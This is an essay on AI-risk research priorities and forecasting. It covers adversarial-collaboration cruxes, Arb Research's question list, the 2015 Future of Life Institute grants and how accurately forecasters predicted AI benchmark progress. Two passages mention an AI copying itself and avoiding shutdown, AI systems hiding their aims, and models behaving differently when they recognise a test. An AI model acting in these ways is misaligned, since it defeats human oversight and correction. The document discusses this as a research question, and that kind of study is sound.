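A question can be informative to two people without helping them agree. If some event would move a worried expert from 20 to 40 per cent and a sceptic from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, both would double their estimates but end up further apart. The institute therefore uses a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people.

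In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions that scored well on this measure through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on a study. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) gives the main findings. The 22 participants were divided into a concerned group of AI experts, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and a sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds) that would be settled by 2030.

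One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could, without human help, copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that one of the top cruxes would close about 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20. The discussions did not move either group much towards the other.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. Their disagreement was therefore partly about how soon serious harm would come and what form it would take, and researchers can't learn much about either from events before 2030.

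*Conditional Trees* reports a similar result. If all four indicators in the combined survey happened, the superforecasters' average estimate would rise almost elevenfold, to about 10 per cent, still well below the 17 per cent the experts gave before any of the indicators had happened.

Even a good crux can fail if people interpret it differently. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its summary on LessWrong, one reader was unsure whether surviving shutdown meant that the remaining copies of an AI system could start new ones, or that the system could break into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought would be much harder. If a test showed only the first ability, the two sides could accept the result and still disagree about whether the crux had been met.

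It is not unusual for such a project to leave most opinions unchanged. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in various fields whether anyone's beliefs had shifted during their collaborations, about 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars could test their disagreement with an experiment, which is not possible for disagreements about the year 2100.

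*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the limits of adversarial collaboration, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The Forecasting Research Institute has put the data online in its *adversarial-collab* files, which list each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, so other researchers can recalculate the rankings with a different measure.

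### Arb Research's long list

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a list of AI questions from Arb Research, a research company. *AI safety forecasting questions*, from about 2023, covers the speed of AI progress, safety, regulation, military uses, public opinion, and how people worried about AI might make things worse. Arb's team gave each question one, two or three stars for importance. The key labels these levels only as "highest", "medium" and "lower", so the stars reflect the team's judgement, not value-of-information scores.

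Arb sorted the three-star questions by what a funder could do with them. Some have more than one label.

| Label | What to do with the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | Put it on a public forecasting site | How much computing power will the largest training run use by 2030? |
| Research project | Pay a think tank or research fellow | When will AI generate most of the design for 15 per cent of new US patents? |
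| Rough estimate | Offer a prize for a good calculation | How much will the world spend on training AI between 2024 and 2040? |
| Data gathering | Ask a group such as Epoch to collect figures | The patent question again |
| Unresolvable forecast | Ask a small group of skilled forecasters | How much extinction risk comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's? |

Many of the easiest questions to check have only one star, such as when an AI system will reach silver-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Several of the three-star questions are hard or impossible to check. One is how long it would take to go from automating 15 per cent of today's labour to automating 60 per cent. Even afterwards, researchers would have to estimate how many hours of work today's goods and services would have needed without AI.

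Arb's team suggested a "resolution council" to settle such questions by judgement. A council would help with the automation question because it could study the evidence afterwards. It would help much less with the question about extinction risk from one training run because, as the team points out, it wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. If a risky system caused no disaster, the council still couldn't tell whether the danger had been 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

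The team warned that using forecasting to discern AI's future "may prove particularly difficult", and its notes on individual questions show some of the reasons. Forecasters who assume a typical amount of safety work and regulation may each imagine a different future, so their answers can't easily be combined. Test scores may mislead if the questions were in the model's training data. A single rough calculation may mean little, although many together could improve people's models of AI progress.

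Metaculus analyst Will Aldred developed a subset of the questions on Arb's list for a series called *The Future of AI*, which covers subjects including frontier models, companies' safety teams and the European Union's AI Act. Arb had expected fewer of its questions to suit Metaculus than Manifold, because Metaculus wants explicit, rigorous wording. It had also recommended Manifold if the funder could use only one site, partly to learn something new, since Metaculus had already run a large AI tournament.

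It makes sense for a site that scores its users to choose questions with clear answers, but those questions then get hundreds of forecasts while some that Arb considered equally important get none. The Forecasting Research Institute faced the same problem when it turned interviews into questions. For example, it decided whether a dangerous pathogen was feasible by polling a panel of experts, which measures what they believe rather than whether anyone could make the pathogen.

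### From an event to a research project

High scores in the institute's studies show which events a forecaster should watch for, but not which research to fund. A study done today can't establish whether AI will have killed a million people by 2050, and can at best improve the estimate of how likely that is.

The same calculation gives the value of such a study. The earlier indicator had a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. If a study done now had a one-third chance of raising that figure to 40 per cent and a two-thirds chance of lowering it to 10 per cent, the forecaster's estimate of a catastrophe would move from 10 per cent to either 15 or 7.5 per cent. The expected squared change is 0.00125, an eighth of the value of seeing whether the indicator happens.

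For the funder choosing between safety and public health, the study is worth about 0.33 units, since an estimate of 7.5 per cent would be just low enough to make public health the better choice. Waiting until 2030 would be worth 2.4 units, but only if the funder can wait and both projects are still as useful by then. If the funder has to choose this year, the study is worth paying for at any cost below 0.33 units.

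## What was studied and funded, and where the 2015 questions stand

A list of research priorities can be judged by whether its makers used a sound process, whether researchers and funders took up its questions, and whether those questions turned out to matter. Success on one of these is only weak evidence of success on the others, since a careful panel can produce a ranking that nobody uses and a few colleagues with no method can pick questions that matter.

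### A checklist from health research

Health researchers often set priorities together with patients and doctors, but many don't explain how they did it. Tong, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)*, found 455 such exercises. They cite a review of 84 exercises on chronic childhood disease, only 50 of which reported how the organisers had collected and ranked topics. In a review of 36 Iranian exercises, 22 listed priorities without giving any methods.

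Tong and colleagues therefore wrote REPRISE, a checklist of 31 items in ten domains. Organisers should report, for example, who led the exercise, how they chose participants, what score or vote excluded a topic, and how they plan to find out whether the priorities had any effect.

REPRISE covers how organisers report their methods, not how good those methods are. Organisers could satisfy the item on ranking methods by reporting that they chose topics at random. *International research priority setting exercises in stroke*, a systematic review, therefore used one checklist to judge methods and REPRISE to judge reporting. REPRISE also excludes methods that don't directly involve the people affected, such as value-of-information estimates.

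The table applies six parts of the checklist to four AI exercises.

| | 2015 survey | 2020 Delphi study | 2025 ratings survey | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Most of AI's effects, short and long term | AI forecasting | Technical safety over two years | Technical safety, where rivals share an interest |
| Participants | Names 5 contributors of lists and 29 commenters, with no rule for choosing them | 15 of 32 invited experts | 53 of 515 invited researchers | More than 100 people from 11 countries in 2025 |
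| Collecting topics | Existing agendas and suggestions, combined in an unexplained way | Open questions, with answers grouped by four facilitators | One published overview, revised after advice from about 15 experts | A committee's draft, based on an evidence review and 13 sets of priorities |
| Ranking | None | Ratings of importance and feasibility | Ratings of importance and tractability, multiplied | None in 2025; three critical problems in 2026 |
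| Feedback | Invites comments and promises new versions | Panel commented on the list but never saw the scores | Experts commented on the list before the survey | Several rounds of comments and revision |
| Putting priorities to use | Guide for applicants to a grants programme | Proposes specific studies | Advises funders | Sorts research by policy area in 2026 |

The 2015 survey does worst on ranking and on explaining why it includes some questions and not others. The Delphi study and the ratings survey are much better documented, so outsiders can find their weaknesses, such as the small number of raters per item. But the 2015 survey has a clear advantage in the last row, because it came with funding.

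*Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research* reviews 91 priority-setting exercises in low- and middle-income countries. It argues that many had no strategy for turning their results into research projects, and that such exercises would often remain one-off events. In *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people about 25 partnerships in which patients, carers and health professionals had agreed on ten research priorities. They did so partly because few earlier studies had followed the priorities after publication.

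### Where the 2015 money went

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute planned to spend about $6 million of it in a first round, and Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 300 researchers requested $105 million, and 37 teams won grants.

The institute's totals don't agree. The annual report gives $7.1 million, but the grants it lists add up to $6.70 million, and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives $6.5 million. Sorting the listed grants by subject produces this division:

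| Subject | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 25 | $4.03 million | 60% |
| Forecasting, strategy and economics | 6 | $1.91 million | 29% |
| Law, ethics and responsible innovation | 4 | $0.56 million | 8% |
| Training in reasoning skills | 2 | $0.20 million | 3% |

Some grants could go in more than one row. A $200,000 project on AI threats to the financial system counts here as technical, and moving it would raise the economics share from 29 to 32 per cent.

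Most of the 29 per cent also went to one grant, the $1.5 million that Nick Bostrom received for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. The other five projects in that row shared $414,000, or 8 per cent of all funding excluding the centre's grant.

Those five projects were quite different from one another:

- AI Impacts received $49,310 to study when AI might reach human level. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, says that this and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over.
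- Seth Baum received $100,000 to map the steps by which people might build superintelligence, estimate how likely each step was, and calculate how much actions such as government safety rules would help.
- Owen Cotton-Barratt received $119,670 to model whether safety researchers should work on near-term or distant problems.
- Michael Webb, an economist at Stanford, received $76,318 to study the transition to an economy with advanced AI.
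- Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, received $69,000 for a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and the future of work.

Work and the economy received about $145,000, or 2 per cent of the money, and nearly half of that was for a single day of talks. Yet the call for proposals had listed labour-market forecasting and policy, and the question of how a society with little employment could flourish. The survey had sixteen numbered questions on employment. The rejected applications are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether few economists applied or the reviewers preferred other proposals.

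Cotton-Barratt's proposal contains an early version of the argument for postponing some questions. He also thought people were naturally short-sighted, and planned to estimate how short-sighted by using past predictions of how society would handle future problems. His model was meant to help funders decide how to divide their money, so the institute was funding research on how to set priorities as well as research on its own priorities.

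### Limits set by the money itself

The donor and the organisers made some of the important choices before anyone applied. When CSER (2015), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, announced Musk's donation, it said most of the money would go to direct technical research. The 60 per cent share is therefore poor evidence that reviewers compared technical and strategic questions and found technical ones better.

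According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the institute also had to spend $2 million of Musk's money each year for three years. Funding a two-year project at $100,000 a year would leave a $100,000 gap in the third year that was hard to fill, so the schedule favoured three-year projects whatever their subject. Open Philanthropy's contribution made shorter projects possible, and its staff helped some applicants spread their budgets over a longer period.

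Finalists were also advised to ask for less than $100,000. Open Philanthropy thought this might have been one reason some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. It also suspected that the pressure on budgets partly explained why few projects were on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks now used to build language models.

### Whether the grants changed what people studied

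The grants were large for the field. Spread over three years, they came to about $2.2 million a year, roughly as much as the Future of Humanity Institute's annual budget and MIRI's 2014 revenue combined. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), those were about $1 million and $1.24 million.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives programme officer Daniel Dewey's impressions after a year and a half. He thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He found nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Another eight were run by people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who, he thought, would quite likely have done something similar anyway.

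He was less impressed with the policy and strategy grants. He counted six, and at least some would probably have gone ahead without the programme. Open Philanthropy said it would probably not have funded them itself, although in 2015 it had named general forecasting as a promising direction. It had low confidence in both judgements because nobody there had examined the projects in depth.

Dewey had helped to draft the priorities paper that accompanied the open letter and to run the grants programme, and the Future of Life Institute's staff reviewed the update before publication. This gave him more reason to report that the programme had worked, so his doubts are more persuasive than his praise.

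Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about relabelling, in which researchers describe work they were already doing as AI safety. For example, a group that checks aircraft software for errors might win a safety grant and continue the same research. The funder would record another safety project even though no one was working on a new problem, so adding up grants would overstate uptake.

The clearest signs of influence are outside the programme. An official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research in the United States, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell argued for including language similar to the institute's call in one of the NSF's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also thought the publicity might have contributed to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, though it had no specific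 evidence of a link. Government agencies have far larger budgets than the institute had, so a few sentences in their calls could plausibly matter more than another dozen small grants.

### Later calls and counts of papers

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* says that the remaining $4 million would go to whichever areas emerged as most promising. Funding many small projects and then giving more to the areas that do well is another way to set priorities. It needs less foresight than ranking areas in advance, but it favours areas that show results quickly. After one year, a project on verifying software may have a working program, while a project on how governments would respond to advanced AI may still have no government responses to study.

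The Forecasting Research Institute says its findings influenced Open Philanthropy's later call for better AI tests. If so, priority research influenced a funding decision fairly directly, though the claim comes from an organisation that Open Philanthropy funds.

Most attempts to measure uptake rely on counting. By April 2017 the 2015 grantees had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops. That is a little over one paper per grant, from projects that mostly had more than a year left to run. These counts show that the grantees were active, but not which of the survey's questions they had answered.

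A count is more useful when someone compares it with a list of priorities. Tong and colleagues cite a study of 14 partnerships between patients and health professionals. Drug treatments made up 18 per cent of the priorities these groups had chosen, but 58 per cent of the clinical trials in the same fields tested drugs, so researchers were not doing what patients had asked for. The same comparison for AI would require sorting papers into the topics of a published ranking. The 105 areas of the 2025 ratings survey could serve as the topics, although 29 of them have no score.

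Even a close match between priorities and papers would not prove that the list had any effect. *Setting Global Research Priorities in Pediatric and Adolescent HIV* describes a group that counted publications after its own exercise and could not clearly attribute them to the priorities it had set. The paper suggests mapping the research again after five to ten years and surveying funders and researchers about whether they had used the agenda. A similar survey would take little effort for the organisers of AI priority-setting exercises. People may overstate how much a well-known list influenced them, but if hardly any funders had read it, that would suggest it had little effect on funding.

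Counting papers by company brings further problems. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep important results private, so a company that stopped publishing would seem to have stopped doing safety research. Publishing every small result would also make a company seem to have done more than one that spent a year on a single large test. Counts leave out advice to governments, safety work inside products, and failed projects that nobody wrote up. The number of people and computers a company assigns to each topic would be a better measure, but outsiders can rarely obtain it.

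### Computing power and who holds it

Another test of a list is whether its questions mattered, and five of the 2015 questions can be compared with what researchers knew by 2025 and 2026. GiveWell warned in 2015 that other people might do the most important work later, when the risks were closer and easier to understand, and that this might make early efforts redundant. So for each question, it also matters whether the list made any difference.

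*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* includes the question "What is the world's distribution of computation, and what are the trends?" The question about trends is largely answered for recent years. At the rates Genewein and colleagues use for prices and spending, the hardware that goes into AI grows by a factor of about 3.75 a year.

The first half is only partly answered. In 2025, MIRI's governance team still listed how much AI hardware exists as a research question. The answer has become more important since 2015, when the distribution of computing power was one item in a group about possible scenarios. MIRI's 2025 plan for halting dangerous AI development depended on finding and monitoring the largest collections of chips.

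The list probably made little difference to the study of growth in computing power. That growth directly affects chip makers, cloud companies and their investors, who would have tracked it anyway. AI Impacts did use its grant to study the related question of when people would have enough hardware to run something as complex as a brain. It compared brains with supercomputers by how fast each can pass messages around a network.

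### The pace of algorithmic progress

The survey included the question of how quickly algorithms tend to improve, and cited Katja Grace's finding that better algorithms had contributed nearly as much to progress as better hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimated that AI algorithms improve about threefold each year.

Because this rate multiplies with those for spending and cheaper computing, the three should be compared by their logarithms, which are 1.10 for algorithms, 0.92 for spending and 0.41 for cheaper computing. Algorithms contribute about 83 per cent as much as hardware if "hardware" includes both the falling price of computing and the growing number of chips, which is close to Grace's result. They contribute 2.7 times as much if it means only cheaper computing. The agreement with Grace may be a coincidence, since she studied older and quite different kinds of program, but it suggests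 that her finding was a reasonable guide.

The survey also called for research on how faster algorithms affect productivity and the economy, and that question is still open. An algorithm that needs a third of the computing power lowers the cost of the same result, but an employer can't work out from that how much more a team will get done. In METR's trial, for example, programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

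The question is therefore partly answered, and the early lists may deserve some credit. Grace had begun this work before the survey existed, but the survey made it known to people applying for grants, and the institute then paid for a year of her project. Companies would have measured their own algorithms anyway, because efficiency saves them money, but they had less reason to publish a comparison with hardware.

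### Which jobs change first

The survey's first question on employment was when and in what order various jobs would be automated. Its examples of markets that AI might disrupt were finance, insurance, actuarial work and many consumer markets. It didn't mention programming. By September 2026, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* named coding and telemarketing as two of the narrow uses in which AI's economic effects had not been disappointing.

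The order in which AI affects jobs is partly known, at least at the beginning, but the survey's framing of the question is out of date. One item assumed that automating some jobs depended on "a particular advance in artificial intelligence", and asked researchers to identify these advances. That framing works if one invention automates driving and another automates bookkeeping. But a single advance, the language model, affected both coding and telemarketing, which have little in common as occupations. A forecaster who had matched each job to its own invention would have expected the two to change at different times.

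There is still no good answer to the survey's question of how much notice an industry will get. Daron Acemoglu's estimate of job losses within a decade is for the whole economy, and doesn't show how long a particular town or trade has before jobs go.

The survey's first numbered item under employment was the concern that real GDP per person might fail to capture the benefits and harms of an economy that relies heavily on AI. Coyle and Poquiz later raised much the same problem, in 2025.

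The list probably deserves little credit for what economists have learned since. It directed very little money to them, and they seem to have influenced it more than it influenced them. Erik Brynjolfsson had co-written *The Second Machine Age*, which the survey cites on several points, before he commented on the draft. In 2015 he led an open letter on the digital economy that more than 1,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. Sixteen laureates signed the 2026 statement that he helped to organise. Economists would very probably have studied AI and work without encouragement from the Future of Life Institute.

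### Whether AI research feeds on itself

The survey suggested several ways to study an intelligence explosion. The most important question is whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI systems did the research. That depends on how much each advance speeds up research and how much more research the next advance requires.

Suppose each advance doubles the speed of research. If the next one requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time. When the first advance takes a year, the second takes nine months, the third less than seven, and even an endless series would take only four years in total. In practice, something such as chips or electricity would run out before then. But if each advance requires three times as much work as the last, each takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even though AI is doing more and more of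 the research.

By 2026 people had begun to measure how much of the research AI does, as in Anthropic's automation index from September 2026. Several groups had called for records of this kind. A rising index would show that AI systems are taking over more of the work, but not whether progress will feed on itself, because it doesn't measure how quickly new advances are getting harder to find. A company would also have to track how much research each comparable improvement required.

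Companies' indexes about themselves also need outside checks. A company might want investors to see a high figure and regulators a low one, and it has to decide what counts as research done by AI. If a person chooses the experiment, an AI system writes and runs the code, and the person interprets the result, the company could reasonably report the AI's share as anything from a third to nine-tenths.

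The question is therefore partly answered. Researchers have better evidence about the amount of automation than about its effect on the pace of progress. Some of the survey's suggestions are out of date, such as using mathematical conjectures as a clue to whether many copies of an AI system could work usefully in parallel. AI companies can now test this directly by giving the same research problem to one agent and then to a hundred.

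This question was prominent in 2015, but it was not among the 38 questions of the 2020 Delphi study and received no score in the 2025 ratings survey. It drew attention again because AI companies began using their own systems for research, which they would have done even if no one had listed it as a research priority.

### How governments and the public respond

The survey's questions about governments ranged from whether they would ban or nationalise AI projects to what would lead them to work together on safety. The evidence on cooperation is encouraging but incomplete. Thirty-three governments back the *International AI Safety Report*, and people from 13 countries took part in the 2026 Singapore meeting. But agreeing on evidence and research topics is much easier than agreeing to limits that would require a country to give up its lead, so this cooperation doesn't show whether governments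 would accept such limits.

In the agendas of 2025, bans and nationalisation still appeared mostly as scenarios. MIRI's team described a worldwide halt and a national project as possible futures, and asked how governments might come to choose them. Researchers can learn something from how states treated earlier technologies, as the survey recommended, but they can't settle the question that way, because a government's choice may depend on an accident or an election that no historical study could predict.

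The survey asked what kinds of development would make the public take AI safety seriously. Surveys of AI researchers and open letters by economists don't answer this, because specialists follow the subject whether or not it is in the news. It is better to ask the general public the same questions before and after major events, and researchers have to start before they know which events will matter.

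The 2015 effort seems to have made the most difference on this question, mainly through the people it brought together. Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter and now chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Russell and Max Tegmark, who drafted the priorities paper, joined Bengio on the committee that prepared the 2025 Singapore text. They might all have become involved anyway, and concern about AI grew for many reasons after 2015. But it is much easier to link the letter to the later statements than to link any line in the survey to a finding.

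In 2015 GiveWell thought it was too early to campaign for regulation, because so little was known about the risks and the policy options. It hoped that more research would make any later rules better thought out. That was a good reason to study how governments would respond, but the largest grant for policy and strategy went to a single centre, so the field's progress on the question depended heavily on that centre.

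### What the lists missed

The largest gap was in deep learning, the kind of AI that people went on to build. The survey suggested looking for dangerous behaviour in OpenCog and Sigma, two designs for general AI that never became nearly as influential as language models. It gave deep learning little space, with an item on how the instability of neural networks could affect systems that learn by trial and error. The grants programme had the same gap. The survey could not have predicted which approach would win, but it could have set out which questions would matter under each of the main ones.

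The survey's chapter on long-term security has separate parts on software, hardware and psychological containment, which are ways to isolate a dangerous system while people study it. Companies instead gave the public access to their models, and some published models that anyone can download and change. Containment still matters for tests, but it can't protect people from a model that is already on thousands of computers.

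The survey did better on deception. It warned that a contained system might hide its aims until people trusted it, and recommended research on inferring an AI system's beliefs and goals from the outside. Some leading models behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a related problem, though nobody has shown that they have hidden aims. Researchers who began the recommended work in 2015 would have had a useful start on this problem.

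The survey says little about companies. Its questions about responses to AI concern governments and the public, and it mentions industry mainly as one of the places where research might happen. It has almost nothing on whether a company would delay a profitable product, tell its rivals about a dangerous result or let outsiders test its models. Three years later, Dafoe's agenda covered competition between developers, and in 2023 GovAI asked experts about 50 company practices.

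Some people had already noticed another gap in 2015. GiveWell wrote that advanced AI might improve or even automate a country's military strategy, and that if a rival expected this, international relations, including nuclear deterrence, could become less stable. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks. GiveWell noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not made such dangers a major focus. The survey covered autonomous weapons and accidental wars, but not how a country might react if it expected a rival to gain this advantage.

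## How accurate the forecasts were and whether they changed decisions

The 2020 Delphi panel gave its two highest importance ratings to checking forecasts of AI progress and to making forecasts useful to decision makers. Forecasters have since done a fair amount of checking, mostly on test scores and other questions that can be answered within a few years. There is much less evidence that anyone used the forecasts.

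### Test scores in 2022 and 2023

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, the test of expert knowledge. The other two covered recognising actions in videos and recognising images altered to fool the system. Forecasters gave a probability for each range of scores, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

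*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. The forecast for MATH was 12.7 per cent, and the best system scored 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1 per cent and the result was about 68 per cent. Forecasters had thought both results extremely unlikely. Their forecasts were also somewhat too low for the video test, but slightly too high for the test on altered images, which was the one most closely related to safety.

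The record score on MATH came out on the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7 per cent, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have been a little too high. The forecasters' main mistake was therefore giving so little probability to a sudden jump. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety gave roughly a one in four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50 per cent in 2026, but the best score passed 50 per cent four years earlier.

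Steinhardt thinks most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, though few had written down predictions he could check. He published his own forecasts in July 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the 2023 result on MATH, 69.6 per cent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41 per cent chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated the MMLU result for the second year running.

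He ranked Metaculus users about level with himself, followed by AI experts and then two groups of superforecasters. The ranking is based on only two tests, and he was judging his own forecasts along with the others. Some of the others had made no forecasts for 2023, so he judged them by comparing their 2024 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus.

Steinhardt also checked his reasoning, which few forecasters do. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models would train on more data. Checking the reasoning matters because two mistakes can cancel out and produce an accurate forecast.

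In the comments, a reader pointed to a later paper in which GPT-4 scored 84.3 per cent on MATH by running code. Another commenter replied that the rules excluded calculators, because a short program can try a thousand answers until one works. Without that rule, the same forecast could be right or almost 15 percentage points off, depending on who judged the result.

### The 2022 tournament

In the broader Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

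| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Progress was faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. But the same general improvement in language models probably contributed to all four results, so they aren't independent surprises.

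Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So these forecasters weren't generally pessimistic about technology, and correcting all their forecasts in the same direction would be a mistake.

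Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was enough to match trend extrapolation but not to clearly beat it. The Delphi panel's high opinion of extrapolation looks justified for questions like these.

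Some evidence suggests that forecasters learn from published scores. One participant in the tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate future progress. The superforecasters as a group raised their forecasts for MATH during the tournament, but their final forecasts were still too low.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel designed to last three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. Many of the questions are about AI's effects on society. For example, the median expert expects that by 2030 AI will assist with 18 per cent of working hours in the United States and use 7 per cent of the country's electricity.

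In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score that AI would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, and its forecast proved too low almost immediately. The median expert predicted 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33 per cent, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

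The organisers of LiveCodeBench Pro keep changing the problems, so later systems could score lower on a harder set. A reader also pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, and GPT-5.2 added two. A system that solves 14 per cent of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty, and a lucky result is more likely when many systems take the test. Under the question's rules only the best score counts, so the forecast was too low, but five problems are weak evidence that AI progress is running five years ahead of expectations.

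Other forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6 per cent. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 62 per cent and the best system scored 82 per cent.

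### When progress was slower than predicted

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each measurable prediction, they calculated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario, and they found an overall pace of about 0.65 times the scenario's.

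At that pace, the progress forecast for the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, so the rapid phase would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would move the phase to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Progress fell furthest short of the scenario on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, while its annual revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The leading American company was perhaps two months ahead of the next at most, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

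Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and their method leaves room for judgement. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the predictions individually would have given 0.75. Their grade for METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete also depends on which forecast is used. Progress on this measure was almost exactly on pace with a corrected version of their model, but at 0.66 of the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error.

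Other people have overestimated progress by more. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public claims, includes a prediction that an AI system would score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2 per cent. Such collections can't show how common these mistakes are, because confident claims are more likely to be noticed and saved.

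According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario predicted two events too late and a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The article still calls the scenario a remarkable success, though the article's author helped write *AI 2027*.

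An error in one part of a model can also outweigh accurate estimates in the others. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a review of two models based on computing power, one of them Biological Anchors. Both models were close to right on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing. But Biological Anchors assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and the review puts the true rate at 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms would improve by a factor of about 3.7 at the first rate and 243 at the second. The 30 per cent estimate came mainly from progress on an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already made the easy improvements.

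### Why a good record says little about AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved short-term questions in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of the main risks by 2100. Accurate forecasters ranged from very worried about AI to hardly worried at all.

One reason is that predicting a test score and predicting AGI require different knowledge. Two people can agree that AI will score 90 per cent on a programming test next year but disagree about whether such a system could run a software project, let alone a company. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 old predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

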